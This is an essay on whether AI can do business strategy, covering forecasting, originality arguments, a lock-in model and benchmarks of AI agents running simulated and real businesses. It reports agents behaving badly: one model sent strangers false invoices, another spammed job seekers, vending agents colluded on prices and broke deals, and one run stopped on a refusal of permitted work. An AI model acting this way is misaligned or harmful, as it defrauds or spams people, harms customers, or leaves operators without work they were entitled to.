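Foresight is worth most when the two plans are equally attractive. It can never raise the payoff above 50, because it only helps the company choose between plans it already has. If somebody thought of a Plan C that earned 55 whatever the rival did, that idea would be worth more than perfect foresight about the other two. The venture tournament tested only how well existing options were evaluated. Csaszar and colleagues think people will still have a role in deciding which questions to ask and in acting on the answers.

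Strategists also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will cut its prices if the company enters its market, rather than just whether the rival will cut them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

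Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak next year. A company has an 80% chance of running an advertising campaign if the economy is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Its sales have a 70% chance of rising in a strong economy and a 20% chance in a weak one, whether or not it advertises. An excellent forecaster would correctly say that sales have a 60% chance of rising if the company advertises and a 30% chance if it doesn't. But the campaign would be a waste of money, because the forecasts differ only because the company is more likely to advertise when the economy is strong.

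The forecaster could correct this by giving separate forecasts for a strong and a weak economy. Ten such yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars. So an AI that is no more accurate than the best people could be much more useful to a strategist, who has to compare many possible actions. But the method works only if the forecaster has thought of the factors that matter, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

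The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization, to measure how much accuracy AI loses on such questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. This should show whether AI can separate causes from coincidences in the game, though the real world is harder to predict.

Decision-makers may also ignore a forecast or misuse it. German leaders in 1917 knew that unrestricted submarine warfare might bring the United States into the war, but went ahead anyway. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is often of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments adopt many policies that hardly any experts support, and that adding an AI to the experts probably wouldn't change much. Its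 author also asked two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, a cause the author's movement was funding heavily. When they answered 1% and 2.2%, the author decided that the question was probably outside their expertise.

That may have been reasonable, since the systems have been tested mainly on short-term questions. But a low probability would not be enough to decide what to do, because even a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth a great deal of money. An AI agent that acted on its own forecasts might benefit more from the same accuracy, because it would not have to persuade a sceptical leader. However, nobody would be there to stop it when a forecast was wrong.

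## Does strategy require original theories that past data cannot supply?

Accurate forecasts help a company choose between plans, but somebody has to think of the plans first. Some strategy scholars argue that AI will fail at this step because it learns from records of the past, while the best strategies depart from what has been done before. Others expect AI to find strategies that people overlook, because it can consider far more possibilities.

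### The argument from flight

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that AI and people form beliefs differently. They say an AI system finds patterns in data and believes things in proportion to the evidence, while people can also hold a belief that contradicts the evidence, work out what would make it true, and run experiments to test it. They call this mismatch between belief and evidence "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to new knowledge, including the knowledge behind a new strategy.

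Their main example is the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Around 1900, the evidence seemed to be against powered flight, which people had attempted for centuries without success. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest struggled to take off. He concluded that human flight was impossible, and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flight attempt in 1896. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in public in 1903, the New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wrights flew about nine weeks after Langley's failure.

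In Felin and Holweg's account, the brothers succeeded in five steps:

1. They began with a belief. Wilbur Wright wrote of being "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".
2. They looked for causes. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, but the Wrights studied how birds positioned their wings to turn, and why earlier machines had failed.
3. They divided the goal into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering.
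4. They designed experiments for each problem. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.
5. They used the new measurements to design an aircraft, which they tested at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, a place with steady wind, open space and soft sand.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among eight scholars, Felin makes a similar argument about Galileo. Felin argues that a language model trained on scientific texts up to 1633 would have rejected the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun, because most of those texts did. Felin suggests testing this on models that researchers in Zurich trained only on writing from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. But those models are small, so a failure would not show what a more capable system could do with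 the same texts.

The flight example shows that a belief can be right before the evidence supports it, but not how often this happens. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case where the belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. The evidence was also less one-sided than LeConte thought. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the fatal one, and the Wrights studied his records closely. LeConte wrongly treated the weight of birds as a limit on machines, a mistake that a better reasoner could have avoided without ignoring any evidence.

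An introductory essay in the journal *Strategy Science*, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, distinguishes four questions that strategists ask, and the distinction helps show which kind of reasoning is in dispute. The examples here are for an airline.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What will happen if present trends continue? | Forecasting next summer's bookings |
| What happens if we do something familiar? | Cutting fares on one route |
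| What would happen if we did something we have never tried? | Selling seats by monthly subscription, as gyms do |
| What would have to be true for a new goal to be possible? | Designing a new kind of airline, as Southwest did |

Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest for the last question, since AI systems already make good forecasts. The essay argues that AI will enter strategy where people can best measure its performance, which may not be where the reasoning is deepest.

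### Do language models favour typical answers?

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) gives a more technical reason to doubt that AI can be original. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and phrases that were common in its training text tend to get high probabilities. The software that picks the next word then often discards the least likely options. In McBride's example, if 90% of the training texts say that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and 10% say that Marlowe did, the model will almost always answer Shakespeare.

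This is useful for finding out what most experts think. But a company gains an advantage by doing something valuable that its competitors are not doing, and few writers will have recommended that. If many companies ask similar models for advice, McBride expects them to move towards the same conventional strategies.

McBride's main business example is Apple's iPhone. Before its launch in 2007, the industry generally assumed that a good phone needed a keyboard or stylus, a removable battery, a simple operating system and a plastic screen, and that an expensive phone also needed a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five assumptions at once. McBride argues that a language model trained on everything available in 2006 would have proposed an improved BlackBerry.

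McBride concludes that language models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". Some of the evidence comes from a 2023 study in which models could decode a common cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8, which is no harder. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems. This training rewards correct answers whether or not they are common, so the older results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

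McBride's conclusion about science proved wrong within the year, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including one of the Millennium Problems. An AI that tends towards typical answers can evidently still find an original one if it can make many attempts and check them.

### Prediction and judgement

An AI could predict everything correctly and still lack information about what its owner wanted. In military studies, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction from judgement, by which they mean deciding what matters. In 1917, German leaders with a perfect forecast of shipping losses would still have had to decide how much risk of war with the United States was worth taking for a chance of early peace.

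The earlier choice between two business plans shows the same thing. With a 20% chance that a rival copies it, Plan B is worth more on average than the safe Plan A, but it may earn nothing for three years. Owners who could not survive that should choose Plan A, and owners with plenty of savings should probably choose Plan B, even though both groups of owners have the same forecast.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *A Thought Experiment*, predict that as AI makes prediction cheaper, people will use more of it and human judgement will become more valuable. Felin and Holweg think this division between AI prediction and human judgement still gives prediction too large a role, because people also have to decide which data to look for. The Wright brothers' most useful data, for example, did not exist until they built a wind tunnel.

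Human judgement will become more valuable only if AI cannot supply it too. An AI could use people's past choices to predict what they would want in many new cases, and busy managers might let it decide. The distinction also offers little protection against the agents that worry Weinstein-Raun, because an agent pursuing its own goals does not need a person to tell it what matters.

### Searching for originality

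In the 2026 debate, Csaszar argues that AI could improve strategy by relaxing the limits on human attention and computation. People can keep only a fairly simple picture of a problem in mind, consider a few options and combine a few opinions. An AI system could use a more complex model of the market and examine millions of combinations of products and customers. One AI agent could propose a plan, another could criticise it, and others could play the roles of competitors and customers.

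Csaszar answers the objection that AI learns only from the past by pointing out that people do too, and that AI doesn't have to think as people do, just as aeroplanes don't have to flap their wings. Csaszar cites early evidence from *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), in which experienced investors rated AI-written business plans higher on average than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But nobody carried out the AI's plans, and investors may like a plan because it resembles others that have worked, so the ratings are weak evidence that the plans were original.

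Gooen rejects the idea that strategy needs a human ingredient that software cannot replicate. Carchidi (2023), in *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?*, takes the opposite possibility seriously and describes AI researcher J. Mark Bishop's argument that computation can never produce real understanding, so AI will always be prone to stupid mistakes. For example, an amateur once beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, by slowly surrounding its stones with a large loop while playing distracting moves in a corner.

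Such weaknesses matter in strategy because opponents look for them. But KataGo still beats almost everyone who plays it normally, whether or not it understands Go. Carchidi acknowledges that Bishop's argument is disputed. Even if the argument is correct, an AI without understanding might make better strategic choices than people, so Gooen has the better case on what AI could achieve.

### Why a business theory is harder to check than a proof

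According to Csaszar, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon debated in 1943 whether an artificial scientist or an artificial chief executive would be harder to build. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can have original ideas. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and there is no comparable way to check a business theory.

McBride argues that telling a language model to reject conventional assumptions would not be enough, because the user would not know which ones to reject. If the phone industry had 20 conventions, there would be 15,504 ways to break exactly five of them. An AI could describe every one, so the difficulty would be in recognising the right design rather than coming up with it.

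Suppose that 15 of these designs would succeed. A perfect checker would approve only those 15. Expert judges who approved 90% of the good designs and only 5% of the bad ones would approve about 14 good designs and 774 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the approved designs would succeed, and a company can't launch 788 phones to find out which.

A second, equally accurate test would leave about 12 good designs and 39 bad ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. The company could then expect to find a success after about four launches. But judges often make the same mistakes. Many experts in 2007 thought people would hate typing on glass, and asking more experts would not have helped. An AI judge that had learned from their writing might also have rejected the best designs because they were unusual.

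The Wrights' wind tunnel was valuable because it gave them new measurements. Companies can learn from prototypes and trial sales in the same way, and an AI agent with enough money and access could run such experiments itself. Felin and Holweg's description of AI as backward-looking does not fit an agent that collects new data. But the flight example is in one respect closer to mathematics than to most strategy. Air flows over a wing the same way whatever rivals do, while a successful trial sale may prompt a competitor to cut its prices.

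Csaszar agrees that the lack of a clear measure of success is the main obstacle, and wants researchers to make strategy easier to verify. Csaszar's proposals include forecasting how share prices will react to companies' announcements and how product launches will turn out, the kind of outcome the venture tournament tested. In *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues propose using language models in experiments to develop and test theories of strategy. Such experiments would cost much less than real launches, but couldn't replace them if the models misjudged how people would react to something new.

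People also lack a reliable test for original plans. Apple, for example, built one early iPhone prototype with a physical keyboard in case the touchscreen failed. The lack of a test limits how much of AI's success in mathematics will carry over to strategy, but it doesn't show that people are better than AI at recognising good original plans.

### Would AI help if every competitor had it?

Felin and Holweg also argue that if every company uses the same AI, their strategies will be similar and none will gain an advantage. This is separate from the claim that AI cannot be original, and either could be true without the other. An original strategy gives no company an advantage if all its competitors receive it at the same time, and an unoriginal AI might still help a company if no other company has one.

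For example, suppose three companies' AIs all discover a new market worth 60 a year, which costs each company 15 a year to serve. A company that entered alone would earn 45, but if all three entered and shared the sales equally, each would earn only 5. A company would do better in a smaller market worth 30, with the same cost, where it would earn 15 if it had no competition. A good AI strategist would consider that its rivals were getting the same advice. If two companies entered the new market and one chose the smaller one, each would earn 15 and none could gain by moving.

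Companies also differ in their data, staff and customers, so the same AI might recommend different strategies to each. Csaszar compares AI with the internet in 1995. Access was becoming widespread, but Amazon and Google saw what the internet made possible and built lasting advantages. Felin and Holweg themselves recommend adapting AI to a company's own theory and private documents.

None of this determines whether AI could be strategically superhuman. If every chess player used the same program, it would give none of them an advantage over the others, but it would still play better than any of them. Equal access to AI could likewise protect companies from one another but leave people vulnerable to an AI agent that acted on its own.

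### When a whole industry delegates its strategy

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, use a mathematical model to ask what would happen if every company in an industry let its own AI choose its strategy. In each period, each AI does the following:

1. It considers a catalogue of business models. The catalogue is finite but may contain trillions of entries, including combinations that nobody has tried.
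2. It estimates what each would earn over a fixed number of future periods and chooses the best.
3. It observes the results of its choice, but not what the alternatives would have earned.
4. It updates its beliefs and chooses again.

Neshenko and Ryall make several assumptions in the AI's favour. They assume that the rules connecting companies' choices to results never change, and that the theories each AI considers at the start include the correct one.

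They prove that the industry will almost certainly settle, after a finite time, into something very close to a "self-confirming equilibrium". Each AI then makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and its forecasts about the results of what it actually does are nearly perfect. Its forecasts about business models it has never tried can still be badly wrong, and it has no reason to test them. Companies may therefore stop trying new business models long before they have tried them all.

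Neshenko and Ryall illustrate this with two companies that sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each company's AI chooses one of three levels of output, and the table shows the company's profit.

| Company's output | Rival makes 22.5 | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 1,013 | 844 | 506 |
| 30 | 1,125 | 900 | 450 |
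| 45 | 1,013 | 675 | 0 |

Both AIs begin by associating higher output with lower prices. They expect profits of about 837 from making 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45, so they choose 22.5. The price is then usually 55, which confirms that low output works well. Neither AI learns that it could earn 1,125 by making 30 units while its rival made 22.5.

Either company could gain by changing its output alone, so this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense. But if both made 30, each would earn only 900. Their ignorance therefore benefits both companies and harms their customers, who pay 55 instead of 40. The AIs have not made an agreement or threatened each other, and neither company has an advantage over its rival.

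The high profits depend on what the AIs believed at the start. With different beliefs, they could have settled on 30 units each. The theorem guarantees that the industry will settle down, but not that it will be profitable.

A manager can restart the learning by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue. Neshenko and Ryall show when this is worthwhile for a manager looking for a cheaper way to operate. In simplified notation, the manager should search if

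p × D × (2w − 1) × S > C + p × (1 − D) × V

where p is the chance of finding a better business model, S is the total value of the savings it would bring, and V is the value of the company's present profits. C is the cost of searching and of any reaction from rivals. D is below 1 and reflects the delay while the industry adjusts. The chance that the industry returns to high profits afterwards, instead of falling into a price war, is w.

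Suppose p is 0.5, D is 0.9, w is 0.8, S is 200 and C is 10. The left side is then 54. If present profits are worth 200, the right side is 20 and the manager should search. If they are worth 1,000, the right side is 60 and the manager should leave the AI alone. So the better the AI has done, the less reason the manager has to search. In the formula, a price war costs only as much as the savings would have brought in. If a war would wipe out the company's profits, managers of profitable companies would have even less reason to search.

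Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense when the catalogue is incomplete and that current AI cannot, so their model doesn't prove that industries need people to keep inventing strategies. An AI that could add to its own catalogue might also restart the learning, and its developers could make it experiment more often. Human managers can get stuck too, because they also see only the results of what they try.

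Lock-in is less likely to last where technology and customers keep changing, because old forecasts would stop working. New companies could also end it, since they have no existing profits to protect. Neshenko and Ryall expect new companies to do more of the inventing if established companies all rely on AI, though the established companies' AIs might learn to keep them out of the market.

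## How well do AI agents run a business over many months?

Neshenko and Ryall assume that AI can run a company well enough to keep it in business. In 2026, researchers tested whether current agents can do this in simulated and real companies. The best agents made large profits in some simulated runs but went bankrupt in others that began the same way. Most of the real businesses have lost money.

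### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave language models a fictional software subscription company, NovaMind, to run for 500 simulated days. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash on the last day. If cash ever falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

Each simulated week, the agent can study 19 tables of company records and use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research, negotiating with large customers and posting on social media. It does most of this by writing and running short programs.

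Much of what the agent needs to know is hidden. Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the company can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. They reconsider their subscription at each monthly bill and cancel if no plan is good enough. The agent has to infer what customers want from records of who subscribes, complains and leaves.

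Costs also come before benefits. Research projects take an uncertain amount of time to finish, and customers may not cancel over a drop in quality until their next bills. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before it began to grow.

Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, partly at random and partly in response to the company. When they respond, they catch up with 20% to 50% of the general improvements they have not yet matched. If NovaMind has improved its product by 10 points for everyone, customers' expectations rise by 2 to 5 points, which cancels that much of the gain. Improvements aimed at a single group of customers are harder to copy. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitors. But these competitors follow a formula, so the agent never faces a rival that plans ahead.

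Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. These are some of the results:

| | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
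| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt by day 59 |
| Rule-based baseline | | $15.8 million |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only the first three models in the table ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. The best runs overstate how well the less reliable models usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed at around day 190, so its average final cash was about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in every run, but lost at least 63% of its starting money each time.

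These figures come from a revised version of the test, so the dollar amounts should not be compared with those from the first version. A Chinese news report on the first version, 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), put Fable 5's best result at $47.1 million, with no bankruptcies in two runs.

### What the simple rule proves

CEO-Bench includes a rule-based baseline, a simple fixed procedure that uses no language model. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and serves only one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It adjusts customer support and computing capacity to the number of customers, but otherwise hardly changes its strategy. It does no market research and never negotiates with large customers.

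This plan is bold for a company with $1 million. With no customers, it would have spent most of the money in just over four months. The plan ended with more money than any of the models did, but it had two advantages over them.

The rule had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues chose it after trying 24 combinations of settings, each for the full 500 days, in the same simulated market that the models faced, whereas the models started each run afresh. The rule also buys its advertising from whichever channel the simulator's own data rates best for its customers, which the models had to work out from sales records.

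Picking the best of 24 rules also exaggerates how good that rule is. If 24 equally good rules had final results that differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of $3 million, the best would typically finish nearly $6 million above the average. Reporting the best of a model's three runs has the same effect, but with the same standard deviation it would add only about $2.5 million. Running the chosen rule in new simulated markets would give a fairer comparison.

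A simple plan could earn at least $15.8 million, and no model found one as good in three attempts. But this result does not show that fixed rules run companies better than language models do, because no real company can try 24 strategies in the same market and then go back and use the best.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the most a company could earn is around $2.2 billion, about 170 times Fable 5's best result. They added up what all 26 customer groups would pay at the highest prices those groups would accept, subtracted costs, and roughly halved the total to allow for delays and lost customers. Their estimate includes more than $420 million of spending on targeted improvements, but they did not check whether a company that starts with $1 million could pay for these in time. They describe the estimate as an approximate calculation, not a strategy anybody has carried out.

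No people took the test, so the scores can't show whether Fable 5 is better or worse than an experienced human chief executive at running NovaMind.

### What the better agents did differently

The stronger models learned more from the company's records. Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three of the weakest models. Choosing advertising channels at random would have put 20% of the money into the best one. The two stronger models exceeded that share, while the three weaker ones fell below it. The stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately.

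They were also better at spotting differences between customers. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by join date and plan. It found that 71% of long-standing customers on one plan had cancelled at their latest bill, compared with 3% on another, and used these rates to predict the next week's income.

Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. This probably contributed to its success, since competitors find such improvements harder to copy and the winning rule also concentrated on one group. The other differences between the models are weaker evidence of why some did better. A model that was better at everything would make better forecasts and earn more, even if it never used the forecasts. Chen and colleagues also found that the stronger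 models wrote "if" more often in their notes, but a model can write about a problem without preparing for it.

The notes also show how long each model kept looking for a better plan. Opus 4.7 soon decided to cut spending, wait and protect its cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things early, built a large customer base and then became passive. By the middle of the run it had no customers left. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers and was still revising its plan in the final weeks.

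GPT-5.6 Sol grew faster than either and then let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420. Running a company down can make sense in a test that ends on day 500 and counts only cash, but in a real company it would destroy the value of future profits.

CEO-Bench represents the whole product by its quality score, so an agent can improve the product but cannot invent a different kind of product. The test measures how well agents allocate resources and adapt, but it barely measures whether they can form the original theories that Felin and Holweg consider essential to strategy.

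### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents run eight competing companies in a shared market for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000. Every week, each agent sets prices, orders inventory, and decides how much to spend on marketing, research and service. It can see its own records and its rivals' public prices, but not their private accounts. A company's result is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus what it was worth at the start.

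Yan and colleagues measured each agent's effect on the others by rerunning the same market with a rule-based company in that agent's place. The other seven agents stayed and could adapt to the change. The study had 27 markets, one for each combination of nine line-ups and three versions of the economy, which gave 24 results for each agent.

| Company run by | Average result | Change in rivals' combined result, compared with the rule |
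|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | +$134,000 |
| Rule-based company | −$47,000 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | −$98,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | +$109,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$518,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$131,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$180,000 |

Five of the eight models lost money on average, but three did better than the rule. Yan and colleagues had also chosen their rule by searching in 75 separate simulated worlds, but they tuned it for nine companies instead of eight. Whether language models beat a simple rule appears to depend heavily on the rule and the market. Qwen's small profit is uncertain because its average changed sign when the researchers repeated some of the runs.

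Some of the losses come from overcrowding rather than poor strategy, because even good strategists can lose money when a market has too many companies. The eight companies compete for a limited number of customers, and as a group they lost money in all three markets without a rule-based company.

Astra and Sol earned similar amounts in different ways. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and took more customers, so its rivals did worse than they had against the rule. Astra repeatedly cut unsold stock and unused capacity. Its rivals lost some sales but reduced their spending by even more. These explanations are tentative, since only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another were fairly stable from run to run.

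### Dividing a budget and running a vending machine

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, also called CEO-Bench, in which a model moves money between the divisions of a company. The model receives conflicting advice from four executives, who run finance, technology, operations and marketing, and has to produce one plan. A fixed program grades the plan on whether it obeys the company's limits, weighs the conflicting advice, takes account of earlier decisions and is suitably bold.

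All five models scored highest on obeying the limits (79 to 93) and lowest on judging how bold to be (58 to 70). Some models followed one executive and ignored the rest, or chose a cautious plan whenever the evidence was unclear. Models that engaged more with the disagreements tended to act less decisively.

The models were small or old, and each tried the 13 scenarios only once. Two models scored far higher on the hardest scenarios than on the easiest, which suggests that chance had a large effect. The grades measure how closely a plan matched the designers' idea of a good one, so they can't show whether it would have made money.

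Vending-Bench 2 is a simpler test of running a business over a long period. The agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It chooses products, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the average final balance over five runs.

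Andon Labs, the AI safety testing company that created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 averaged about $5,700, or 9% of that. Andon Labs calculated the human figure without anyone having to find the strategy while running the machine. Agents therefore have a lot of room to improve, but the estimate doesn't measure how far behind people they are.

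Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the simulation with three competing vending machines. Agents agreed on prices by email and then broke the agreements. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182.

### Businesses with real money

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for much less than they cost. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later talked a similar AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

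Andon Labs then opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. By September only $60,000 of the money was left, and the shop's revenue was far less than the cost of running the AI, according to newspaper reports quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop sold board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few drinks. A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers, although the location was good.

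Some of the $40,000 probably went on opening the shop, and many new shops lose money in their first few months. There is no identical shop with a human manager to compare it with. Human staff also do all the physical work, and one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

An AI-run café in Stockholm has done badly too. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model replaced it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that its AI costs were at least as high as its revenue on many days. Cheaper AI would reduce the losses, but the café would still need more customers.

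The latest models did no better in a much shorter test. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of 15 online businesses that three models invented and ran with $1,000 each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but they could not contact strangers to sell to them and had to deliver every order within 24 hours.

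| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Leaving all the money in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at building a business. Three days is also too short to judge a plan that might take months to pay off.

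Fable 5.2 spent about $1,711 and took in $698, mainly from same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertisements would have brought in about $1,640, almost as much as it spent. These figures exclude the cost of running the AI, which would have made every loss larger.

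The startup Bottleneck Labs gave its agents fewer rules. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing, and the experiment cost nearly $3,200, mostly for running the AI. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

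### Which failures are failures of strategy?

An agent has failed at strategy if it chose badly with the information it had. Some of the losses have other causes, so better strategic judgement would not prevent them.

Luna, for example, failed to act on a staff policy because it had forgotten the policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna dismissed the employee only after someone reminded it of rules it had written. Luna judged the case well once it had the right information, so this was a failure of memory. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the shop floor for a loose coaster and asking staff to pick it up, which was a failure of perception.

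In other cases, the problem was the software around the model, which controls what the model sees, which tools it has and when it acts. Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, two popular programs for AI agents, instead of their own simple software. Both models took fewer actions per day and earned less. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software engineering caused the drop. Since the models had not changed, a CEO-Bench score measures the model and its software together.

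A model's safety training can also interrupt the business it runs. One of Fable 5's first three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, according to the *CEO-Bench* project page (Chen et al., 2026). In the other two, the software sometimes sent Opus 4.8 requests that Fable 5 had refused.

| Failure | Example | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Opus 4.7 cut spending early and waited | Better judgement |
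| Memory | Luna forgot its own staff policy | Better records, and software that retrieves them |
| Perception | Luna mistook an electrical cover for a coaster | Better vision |
| Surrounding software | Fable 5 earned less through Claude Code | Different instructions and tools |
| Refusal | One Fable 5 run stopped | More precise safety training |

Some failures are harder to classify. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, almost every agent paused itself for most of the 72 hours, and Meta's Muse did so for more than 40 hours in a row. Muse may have judged there was nothing useful to do, or it may have set a timer and had no way to wake up early.

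Memory and strategy are also hard to separate in CEO-Bench. At the start of each simulated week, the software erases the agent's history, keeping only the instructions and a file of the agent's notes. An agent may make a bad decision in week 40 because it has lost a fact it knew in week 10, but deciding which facts will matter 30 weeks later is partly a strategic judgement.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, which left agents much less to remember, and every model they tried still finished with less than $1 million. They conclude that models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. That may be too harsh. The company starts with no customers and bills monthly, so even an excellent manager might not recover the first weeks' spending in 50 days.

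Giving the agents the winning rule's plan at the start would be a better way to find the cause. If they then earned about $15 million, their main weakness would be finding a good plan, whereas if they still went bankrupt, it would be carrying one out.

Several of the real failures look strategic. Andon Market stocked goods that few people wanted, and Luna found no profitable alternative during five months of poor sales. Qwen's false invoices were a bad plan as well as dishonest, because people rarely pay for work they did not order.

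### How fast are the results improving?

In simulations, the best results have improved very quickly. On the revised CEO-Bench, Anthropic's best run rose from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million with Fable 5. OpenAI's rose from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was added after the June results. OpenAI's 340-fold increase exaggerates the change in ability, because GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run and failed to keep it.

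CEO-Bench has no published scores for models released since September 2026. CEO Arena includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose average result was about $18,000 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But when Yan and colleagues compared each model with the rule in the same position, Sol beat the rule by $132,000 and Astra by $116,000, so there is no clear evidence that Astra is better at this task.

Progress with real money is harder to measure because each experiment had different rules. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the agent took over a phone app with 61 users, gained five more and earned nothing. The seven models in the September experiment also earned nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales in December, but this isn't clear evidence of progress because the model had more than three times as much money and was selling just before Christmas.

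Reliability has improved much less than the best results. On CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each went bankrupt in two of three runs, and Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each did so in one. These failures matter because a real company can't be rerun, though three runs are too few to measure a bankruptcy rate precisely.

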